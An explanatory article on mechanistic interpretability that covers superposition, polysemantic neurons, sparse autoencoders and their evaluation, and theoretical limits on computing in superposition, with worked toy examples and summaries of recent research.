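# Superposition and sparse decomposition in attribution graphs and parameter decomposition

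## Neurons, features and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs, down to individual numbers and the operations on them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares this to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Neurons are the obvious unit to start from, but in language models they have mostly been poor units of analysis, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons or dimensions, so the representations overlap.

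Two families of methods try to undo the overlap. Attribution graphs show how a network reached one output, usually after a step that splits its internal states into a small number of active parts. Parameter decomposition, the approach of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), splits the trained weights into parts that sum to the original weights. Only a few of these parts are needed for any one input. Both methods assume sparsity, meaning most parts are inactive most of the time.

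### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each made up of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the result into a score for every possible next token, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities.

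Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Here, "reading" from the stream means only multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" to it means only adding the output of another matrix. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it, so a layer near the bottom can directly affect one near the top.

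An MLP layer works on each token position separately. Its input matrix turns the stream into one number per neuron, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and its output matrix maps the results back to the stream. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons before and after that point each outnumber the dimensions of the stream connecting them by 100 to 1.

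Attention heads move information between positions. Each head's query and key matrices together determine how much it takes from each earlier token. Its value and output matrices determine what it takes and what it adds at the destination. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their results independently. Each works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

All these matrices are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input, such as the stream vectors, neuron values and attention patterns. Studying activations shows what the network did on the inputs tested. The weights determine what the network would do on any input, but nobody can read that off a grid of a million numbers.

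A rank-one matrix is easy to interpret because it reads one direction and writes one direction. It has the form *u vᵀ*, where *u* and *v* are vectors. Given an input *x*, it takes the dot product *v·x*, which measures how far *x* points along *v*, and returns that multiple of *u*. The part of *x* at right angles to *v* doesn't affect the output. Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and the sum may use more of them than necessary. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a decomposition with more rank-one pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

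Three measuring tools come up often. Ablation means setting part of a network to zero or to its average value, or scaling it down, and then running the network again to see what changes. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero, and a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another by averaging the logarithm of their ratio under the first distribution. Researchers use it to measure how much an altered network's predictions differ from the original's.

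### Polysemantic neurons and feature directions

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron in an image model that fires for two types of animal faces and for car bodies. In a language model, such a neuron might respond to city names, date formats and programming keywords.

Most neurons in language models seem to be of this kind. Lawrence Chan's 2024 post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of some 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half the variance in their neuron's activity. That figure is old, and it doesn't separate neurons that respond to several things from those that respond to nothing describable or that GPT-4 described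 badly. Judging by eye can instead make neurons look more interpretable than they are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that most strongly activate a direction. They found coherent-looking patterns for random directions about as often as for real neurons.

If neurons are the wrong unit, the usual alternative is the feature, a property of the input or context that the network represents, whether or not any method has found it. Features are hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but this would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, which would exclude a chemical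 regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered before any chemist. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

The working assumption is that features correspond to directions. If feature *i* has value *fᵢ* and direction *wᵢ*, the activation vector is the sum

*h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …*

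and the natural way to read a feature back is to take the dot product of *h* with its direction. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also a practical argument: a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature stored this way in a single step. The assumption does not hold everywhere. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, and Shi and colleagues list quantities that vary along curves. How common these exceptions are, nobody knows.

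In this picture, a neuron that responds to one thing is a feature whose direction lies along a coordinate axis. There is no reason to expect such alignment in the residual stream, because one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and have the same model. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the axes special and tends to align features with them. It is therefore puzzling that many MLP neurons are polysemantic.

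### The superposition hypothesis

A space of *n* dimensions can contain at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can contain grows exponentially with *n*. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, in which one feature adds unwanted signal to the reading of another. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because overlapping features seldom occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes this regime with a chain of inequalities: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

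Three features in a plane are enough to see it working. Shi and colleagues use three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, for instance

*w₁* = (1, 0), *w₂* = (−1/2, √3/2), *w₃* = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is −1/2. The features are stored by multiplying each value by its direction and adding the results. The matrix that does this is a sum of three rank-one matrices, one per feature. The features are read by taking the dot product of the stored vector with each direction and applying a ReLU.

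| Features at value 1 | Stored vector | Readouts | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the readout is exact for any positive value. With two on, each lowers the other's readout by a half. The readout still identifies the right pair but gets their values wrong, and doubling every readout to correct them would make the single-feature readout wrong. With all three on, the vectors cancel and the result is identical to having no features on, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

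How well this scheme works depends on how often the bad rows occur. Suppose each feature is on independently with probability 1/10. Then about one in ten of the inputs with at least one feature on has two or more on. If the probability is 1/100, the fraction falls to about one in a hundred.

### What the toy networks did

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would learn such arrangements on its own. They generated inputs made of *n* artificial features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplied each input by a matrix *W* to compress it into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*. It then multiplied the result by the transpose of *W*, added a bias to each readout and applied a ReLU. The researchers trained it to minimise the squared error in reconstructing each feature, weighted by an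 importance they had chosen for that feature.

A network with two dimensions and five features of varying importance represented more of the features as sparsity increased. When the features were always present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

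A version without the ReLU never did this. It kept the *m* most important features and ignored the rest, however sparse they were. The reason shows in the loss, which for the linear network behaves like

Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(1 − |*wᵢ*|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *Iⱼ*(*wⱼ·wᵢ*)²

where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum is interference, which rises as they overlap. For a linear network the interference always eats up whatever an extra feature would gain. Adding the ReLU makes negative interference free whenever only one feature is on, as in the top row of the table, and a slightly negative bias can push small positive interference below zero as well. Extra features then become worth having, provided they are rare.

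Changes from one arrangement to another tend to be abrupt. In the smallest case, with two features and one dimension, the network can represent only the first feature, represent only the second, or place them at +1 and −1 and fail on inputs where both are active. As the experimenters varied sparsity and relative importance, the best solution jumped between these three options.

In larger runs, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed surprisingly regular geometric arrangements. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared overlaps of all the vectors (itself included) with its direction. For the triangle above, that is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and three features at 2/3 each use up the two dimensions exactly. In the trained networks, the fractions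 clustered at values such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The team suspected that at least part of this pattern is peculiar to the toy model, and real features would distort it in any case because they differ in importance and tend to occur together. When they made features correlated, the networks placed those that occur together at right angles if there was room, and those that never occur together in opposite directions.

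These networks have no neurons in the middle, only a plain vector. A variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer does have them, and it bears directly on the puzzle about polysemantic neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron carried a single feature as long as features were on at least half the time. Below about 8% every neuron carried several, and in between the two kinds sat side by side in one network. (The team trained 1,000 networks at each setting and reported the best, so an ordinary training run might look messier.)

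Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results in comments published with the paper. The Redwood group added that the boundaries between arrangements differ considerably under other activation functions. So superposition occurs in small networks under conditions that are not especially contrived. The evidence for real networks is more circumstantial, because nobody has a list of their true features to check against. Like the small networks, they contain clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. In the image model InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons also grows with depth, where one would expect features to occur less often.

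### Polysemanticity without superposition

The circumstantial case for superposition relies heavily on polysemantic neurons, but superposition is not the only thing that produces them. Suppose two features lie exactly along the axes of two neurons, and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The first neuron now carries (*f₁* − *f₂*)/√2 and the second (*f₁* + *f₂*)/√2, so both are polysemantic and respond equally strongly to each feature. Yet the directions are still perpendicular, and a readout along the first one returns *f₁* exactly, regardless of the value of *f₂*. The two features fit in two dimensions without interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the architecture determines the axes and training determines the feature directions, so the two need not match.

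Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition or rotation. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Random initial weights sometimes put two features on the same neuron, and regularisation or noise during training can keep them there. Chan's post lists nonlinearly represented features, and compositional codes with no separate underlying features, as other possible causes.

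If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But polysemanticity can have other causes, so counting polysemantic neurons cannot show how much superposition a trained model contains. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes.

The causes need different remedies. Choosing better axes completely fixes the rotated pair, but it can't separate the three vectors in the plane, because a rotation preserves the angles between them and a plane has only two axes. Recovering those three features requires a further assumption about the inputs. Both families of methods assume that only a few features are active at a time.

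## Why sparse use makes overlapping parts recoverable

Reading features out of an activation vector means solving a system of equations. If a layer has *m* dimensions and represents *n* features along known directions, each activation vector gives *m* equations in *n* unknown values. When *n* exceeds *m*, infinitely many sets of values produce the same vector, so the equations alone can't determine the right one. But if the features are sparse, meaning only a few are on at once, the solution that uses the fewest features may well be the true one, and under certain conditions it must be.

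With the three directions at 120 degrees, the argument works in some cases and fails in others. It works when features 1 and 2 have value 1 and feature 3 is off. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same number *t* to all three values leaves the stored vector unchanged. The candidates are therefore (1 + *t*, 1 + *t*, *t*), where *t* is at least zero because feature values in this example cannot be negative. The candidate with *t* = 0 has two features on, and all the others have three. Picking the sparsest candidate recovers (1, 1, 0) exactly, whereas the ReLU readout gave a half for each active feature.

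The same rule fails when all three features are on at value 1, because the sparsest candidate is then (0, 0, 0). It also fails if negative values are possible, since −1 on feature 3 alone produces the same vector as features 1 and 2 together. A vector made from *k* features has only one explanation that uses *k* or fewer if no combination of at most 2*k* directions cancels to zero. This is because if two different sets of values, each with at most *k* features on, gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave such a combination. In the plane, no two of the three directions cancel, which guarantees recovery for one active feature. Recovering two active features requires a further condition, such as the ban on negative values.

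### Two features in one dimension

Finding the sparsest solution takes a search, but a neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum and apply a nonlinear function. Shi and colleagues give an example of what such neurons can recover. They use the toy networks' arrangement of two features at +1 and −1, which stores the single number *h* = *f₁* − *f₂*. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as the positive part of *h* and the second as the positive part of −*h*. It errs only when both features are 1, in which case it outputs 0 for both.

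That happens with probability *p*², which is therefore the mean squared error for each feature. The variance of each feature is *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of variance the decoder explains is

*R*² = 1 − *p*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*).

This is 89% when *p* is 1/10 and 99% when *p* is 1/100. It approaches 100% as the features get rarer.

A linear decoder can only multiply *h* by a number and add a constant. Each feature contributes half the variance of *h*, and a linear decoder cannot separate the two contributions, so it never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe, a linear map that researchers fit to predict a property from activations, can therefore score badly on a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

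### How wide the layer must be

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, covers the general case. The number that matters most is *k*, the number of features on at once, and the total number *n* matters much less. As Shi and colleagues report the classic result of Candès and colleagues (2006), a width of order

*k* log(*n*/*k*)

is enough to recover every combination of *k* active features exactly. The decoder solves an optimisation problem for each input. Among all the sets of values that reproduce the vector, it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This sum is a practical substitute for the number of active features, which is much harder to minimise directly.

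A single linear map needs more width than sparse optimisation. Garg and colleagues (2026), as reported by Shi and colleagues, show that a width of order *k*² log *n* suffices for a fixed error tolerance. They also prove that, for *k* up to about log *n*, the width must grow at least nearly that fast. Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of active features doubles the width needed for sparse optimisation but quadruples it for a linear map. With either decoder, the total number of features can grow exponentially with width if *k* stays fixed. The linear bound covers the worst case over all combinations and signs of feature values, so a linear readout may do better on typical inputs. A linear map followed by a ReLU has no comparable general bound, because its accuracy depends on the inputs.

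These guarantees assume that activations are weighted sums of feature directions, with few features on at once. The matrix of directions must also, roughly, come close to preserving the length of every sparse vector. Random directions usually meet this condition if the layer is wide enough. Wide spacing does not ensure it. The triangle's directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, yet they sum to zero. The guarantees also assume that the directions are known. In a trained network they are not, so a method has to estimate the directions and the feature values together, and the bounds above do not cover that problem.

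### Sparse autoencoders

Estimating both together is called dictionary learning. It grew out of sparse coding, which represents each data point as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. Olshausen and Field used sparse coding in 1996 to model the visual cortex. Arora and colleagues (2018) applied it to word embeddings and recovered separate directions for the senses of ambiguous words.

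The usual tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc), *ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

where *h* is the activation vector and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Each entry of *z* is a latent, the autoencoder's estimate of one feature's value. The matching column of *W*_dec is the estimated direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give 16, 32 and 64 as typical ratios of latents to dimensions. Training minimises the average of

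|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σᵢ |*zᵢ*|

over many activation vectors. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the same sum of absolute values that compressed sensing minimises, and λ sets how much error the autoencoder will trade for sparsity. L0 is the number of nonzero latents, which researchers usually report as an average per token.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of latents that stay active, so several newer designs control L0 more directly. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A transcoder is trained in much the same way, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

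An SAE's encoder is one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear step. It doesn't search for the sparsest solution, so the compressed-sensing guarantee doesn't apply to it. Shi and colleagues trace an argument for this restriction to Bricken and colleagues (2023). The argument is that the network's own layers can't run such a search, so a feature that only a search can read may be of no use to the network. This seems reasonable but remains untested.

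### Three kinds of sparsity and one aim

"Sparse" can mean that few parts are active on an input, that few connections link the parts, or that each part has low rank. A network can be sparse in one of these senses but not another. For example, it might use only three parts on some input even though each part is a dense, full-rank matrix.

The SAE loss penalises active parts but not the number of connections between them, and each latent has a single direction by design. Researchers get a sparse graph later by discarding whatever has little estimated effect on the output. Marks and colleagues (2025), reviewed by Shi and colleagues, built their graphs of SAE latents this way.

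Two parameter decomposition methods limit both the number of active parts and their rank, but neither penalises the number of connections. For each input, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) selects the parts with the most estimated influence on the output and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the others. The loss also includes the singular values of each active part's matrices, raised to a power between 0 and 1. Rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so this is a smooth substitute for rank. The later *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* fixes every part at rank one and penalises causal importance, a learned estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether removing a part would change the output on a given input. It also tests removing unused parts in many combinations.

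The approaches all favor short descriptions. Braun and colleagues start from the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of some data is the shortest one. They apply it to the mechanisms a network uses on each input, so a description gets longer with each additional active component and with each component's rank. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long.

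The same idea fits activation dictionaries, although the SAE loss only approximates it. One of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained has 73,728 latents for a stream of 2,304 dimensions, with about 160 latents active at a time. Identifying the active latents takes roughly 1,640 bits. Those bits and the latents' values replace a list of 2,304 numbers, with some reconstruction error. The result describes a state of the network, whereas a parameter decomposition describes the network's computation, which may use different parts.

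The premise of sparse use needs separate support for weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* assumes that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. There is some reason to believe this, since weights that read directions at right angles to the current activations contribute nothing, and neither do weights that read from a ReLU neuron that is off. The compressed-sensing bounds don't help here, because the weights are fully known and the open question is how to split them.

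### When the sparsest description is wrong

Minimising the SAE loss perfectly can still produce the wrong dictionary. Suppose one feature is "begins with S" and another is "is the word *short*", so the second is never active without the first. A correct dictionary has a latent for each feature, and both activate on "short". Another dictionary could give one latent the first feature's direction and the other the sum of both directions. It reconstructs every vector equally well but needs only one latent on "short", so its loss is lower. This sparser dictionary is misleading because its "begins with S" latent doesn't activate on "short".

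Chanin and colleagues (2025), who call this absorption, found this case in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their latent for words beginning with S did not fire on "short". A latent for the word itself fired instead, and removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing the latent no longer had this effect once they had taken out its component along the first-letter direction.

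Makelov and colleagues (2025) built a starker example from data with two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower combined loss than the best two-latent dictionary. The loss penalizes the latents in use but not the size of the dictionary, which a full description length would include. This is one cause of feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one.

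### Tests with known features

Training can fail to find the right directions even when they exist. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each of four autoencoder designs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions (cosine similarity above 0.8), while TopK recovered 99.9%. In the more realistic case where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and TopK 43%, nearly all from the most common features.

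TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit allows fewer alternative solutions. On this evidence, good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the features.

For real activations, the researchers instead compared ordinary autoencoders with constrained ones. In one version, they gave the latents random directions and kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at or above 0.8 throughout training. In Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160, the constrained JumpReLU autoencoder explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the fully trained one. The constrained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.88 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, which tests whether a language model can predict when a latent fires from a written description of it. The constrained autoencoders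 also scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single latent had to detect a concept such as sentiment. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether swapping latents can change one fact the model gives, such as placing Paris in Japan, without changing other facts it gives about Paris.

These results weaken the case for treating such scores as evidence of real features. They are less damaging to the autoencoders themselves, because a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction still allows quite a lot of learning. A unit vector at that angle (37 degrees) can have a component of 0.6 in a direction perpendicular to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, also trained freely. With the directions frozen, explained variance fell to 58%, and editing scores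 were 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 under full training. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs".

Some other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents at a time to control how GPT-2 small completes sentences about who gave something to whom, and frozen random directions worked much worse than trained ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used networks trained on chess transcripts, where the board state provides a list of known properties. Their best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while dictionaries trained on a network with random weights scored 0.01. Linear probes reached 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some information that the network had.

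### Sparse structure in untrained networks

Networks with random weights raise a different doubt, since they have no learned features for a dictionary to recover. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. In the larger models, the automated interpretability scores were often close for the trained and randomised versions. The scores fell to near chance in a control where every occurrence of a token received a fresh random embedding.

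The structure in the control may come from the text, which is already sparse because any given word is rare. A random network may preserve that sparsity in its activations. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks might amplify or create sparse structure, and leave the question open. In any of these cases, an autoencoder could describe the activations correctly without revealing anything about what the network learned.

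Interpretability scores don't capture every difference between trained and randomised models. In the trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in deeper layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The scores did differ for the smallest Pythia model and for the one-layer models that Bricken and colleagues studied. A high score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a dictionary trained on a randomised copy of the model.

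### What the dictionaries leave out

If activations were nothing but sparse sums of features, a large enough dictionary should reconstruct them almost completely. So far none has. Engels and colleagues (2025), as Shi and colleagues report, fitted the unexplained share of variance at one layer of Gemma 2 9B by the curve

0.186 + 2.708 *N*^(−0.317)

where *N* is the number of latents. This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, and it levels off at 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries they measured, and a different method might get below it.

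Part of the remainder may be noise. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their errors, and they found that widening a dictionary hardly helps on purely random data. But some of the remainder has structure, since a linear function of the activation predicts a fair amount of the error, and larger dictionaries tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. This structure could come from rare features that the dictionary never learned, from curved features, or from a dense component. A dense component would violate the premise of sparse use because it is always active.

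The share of variance explained does not show how much of the computation is missing. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors from their graphs severely disrupted the model, so the model relied on the unexplained part. A direction can also have high variance but little effect on the output. In a 2024 paper on training dictionaries to preserve a model's output, Braun and others found that an ordinary autoencoder had devoted 593 latents to one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's predictions, and a dictionary trained to preserve both the output and later activations used only two latents for it.

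## Superposition in the weights: computing as well as storing

Even with a perfect dictionary, one that had a latent for every feature and every direction exactly right, the weights between features would be hard to interpret. A network with more features than dimensions has more pairs of features than weights, so each weight serves many connections, and those connections interfere with each other.

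The number of connections the weights can carry depends on whether the network only stores features or also computes with them. Storing a feature means giving it a direction from which a decoder can recover it. Computing means producing new features from old ones, which usually takes a nonlinear step. A network computes in superposition when it computes more of these new features than it has neurons. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues mainly demonstrate storage, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the computation in them as largely trivial.

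Computing with features also puts a stricter demand on how they are stored. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show that a flat boundary can separate "on" from "off" for each of two features even when no MLP layer can make "both are on" separable this way. The gap between the "on" and "off" readings can be too small for the next layer to use. They therefore require each feature to have a linear readout that is within a fixed error of the true value on every input.

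### Many ANDs from few neurons

Hänni and colleagues study a task they call universal AND. The network receives *m* features, each 0 or 1, and has to compute the AND of every pair. A ReLU neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

Their more efficient construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on, but its output doesn't show which ones. To read "A and B", one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both A and B.

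For example, suppose there are 40,000 neurons and each includes any given feature with probability 1/20. About 100 neurons include both A and B. When only A and B are on, all of these neurons output 1, so their average output is 1. When only A and C are on, about 5 of the 100 also include C and fire, so the average is about 0.05. When only C and D are on, the average is about 0.0025. So 40,000 neurons can replace 499,500, with small errors, as long as few features are on at once.

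If each input feature has its own dimension, and the error and the number of active features stay fixed, the required width grows only as a power of log *m*. It grows faster if the inputs are themselves in superposition. In that case, the abstract gives a width of order *m*^(2/3) and a theorem in the body gives √*m*, both ignoring logarithmic factors. Both widths require fewer neurons than there are inputs, and far fewer than there are pairs of inputs. Hänni and colleagues also add error-correcting layers, which let a deep network of width *d* emulate Boolean circuits of width about *d*^1.5, provided few of the circuit's values are on at each step.

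Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights also almost certainly has an accurate linear readout for every AND. They take this as a sign that real networks may use something similar. The result is also a reason for caution with probes, because a probe could find "A and B" in a layer that nobody trained to compute it.

### A limit on computing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound by counting. The network has *m* Boolean inputs, of which at most two are on, and must compute *m′* chosen ANDs in a specified order. The same architecture must handle every choice and ordering of ANDs, so its parameters need enough bits to distinguish them. Specifying 10,000 ANDs in order from the 499,500 pairs above takes about 189,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 24,000 weights, or a square matrix with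 roughly 154 rows.

In general, the parameters need on the order of *m′* log *m′* bits. With square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the width must therefore be at least of order

√(*m′* log *m′*).

Equivalently, *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* such functions. This bound holds even if the network gets some inputs wrong. By contrast, storing *m′* sparse features requires only a width of order log *m′*. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the number of functions a layer can compute, but roughly squares the number of features it can store.

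The bound is close to the best possible, since Adler and Shavit also construct a network of width about √*m′* log *m′* that makes no errors. Its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. In the simplest version, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs feed into those neurons, and a bias of −1 keeps the neurons off unless both inputs are on. Further layers average away the noise from overlapping sets. Inputs that appear in many ANDs need a different arrangement, because their channels would interfere too much. Adler and Shavit report that their later work with Dan Alistarh found output channels in small networks after ordinary training.

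Universal AND doesn't contradict the bound, even though Hänni and colleagues compute about *m*²/2 functions with far fewer than *m* neurons. It is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify a choice of pairs, and the readout vectors that pick out each pair don't count towards the width. The bound is weaker when the order of the outputs doesn't matter, and both results concern Boolean functions of very sparse inputs. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the width grows exponentially with the number of inputs that are on.

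### Packing whole circuits into one network

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, replace the logic gates with small neural networks. They consider how one large network can perform the computations of *T* small ones, each with *n* parameters, when at most *k* are active on a given input and each can tolerate a little noise. They conclude that the large network needs about *kTn* parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of circuits that fit therefore grows with the number of weights, whereas without superposition it would grow with the number of neurons.

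An edit to the post in 2025 acknowledged that some of the mathematics was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects it. In the original construction, errors grew too fast from layer to layer. The new one spreads each circuit neuron over several network neurons and allows neurons from two different circuits to share at most one of them. If the circuits are *d* neurons wide, the network is *D* neurons wide and *z* circuits are active at once, the maximum number of circuits is about

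*D*²/(*z*²*d*²),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Capacity still grows with the square of the width, as in Adler and Shavit's bound.

The errors arise because an inactive circuit's activations are zero, but its weights are still part of the matrix. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones, whose weights process the leak and can return it to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. With thousands of inactive circuits, this noise would soon overwhelm the signal. The construction prevents this by requiring inactive circuits not to respond to small inputs, which keeps most of their neurons off. The returning noise first appears in the second layer, so it does not occur in a toy model with one layer.

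*Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected framework by hand-coding a network's weights. A comment under the post says that the framework works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough for a laptop. The *T* circuits have more neurons in total than the network only if *Td* exceeds *D*, which is possible within that limit only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. At 1,000 times as wide, the limit is 4,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. This gain is modest, and small toy models may be the wrong place to look for it.

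### Virtual weights and interference weights

If one latent writes direction *u* to the residual stream and a later latent reads direction *v*, the virtual weight between them is the dot product *v·u*. It gives the direct effect of one unit of the earlier latent on the later latent's input, and it is the same for every prompt. Some virtual weights reflect connections the network uses, while others, called interference weights, are nonzero only because the two directions happen to overlap.

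The three feature directions at 120 degrees have both kinds. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the toy networks as circuits that should copy each feature only to itself. In this arrangement, each feature has the intended virtual weight of 1 to itself, but a weight of −1/2 instead of 0 to each of the others.

In larger spaces the individual overlaps are smaller, but there are many more of them. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, positive or negative. Suppose a latent should respond to one other latent, with a virtual weight of 1, and 10,000 unrelated latents write in random directions. If 100 of these are active at size 1 with random signs, their contributions partly cancel and the typical noise is

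√100 × 0.036 ≈ 0.36.

A threshold can usually separate a signal of 1 from that noise. If all 10,000 were active, the noise would be about 3.6 and would hide the signal. This doesn't happen in a sparse network, so there is little training pressure to remove the overlaps.

Someone reading the weights, however, sees all 10,000 overlaps. More than 50 of them would exceed 0.1 in magnitude, so a real connection of 0.1 would not stand out. An attribution graph for a single prompt avoids most of this problem because each edge scales with the activity of its source latent, so inactive latents drop out. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main motivation for studying attribution graphs.

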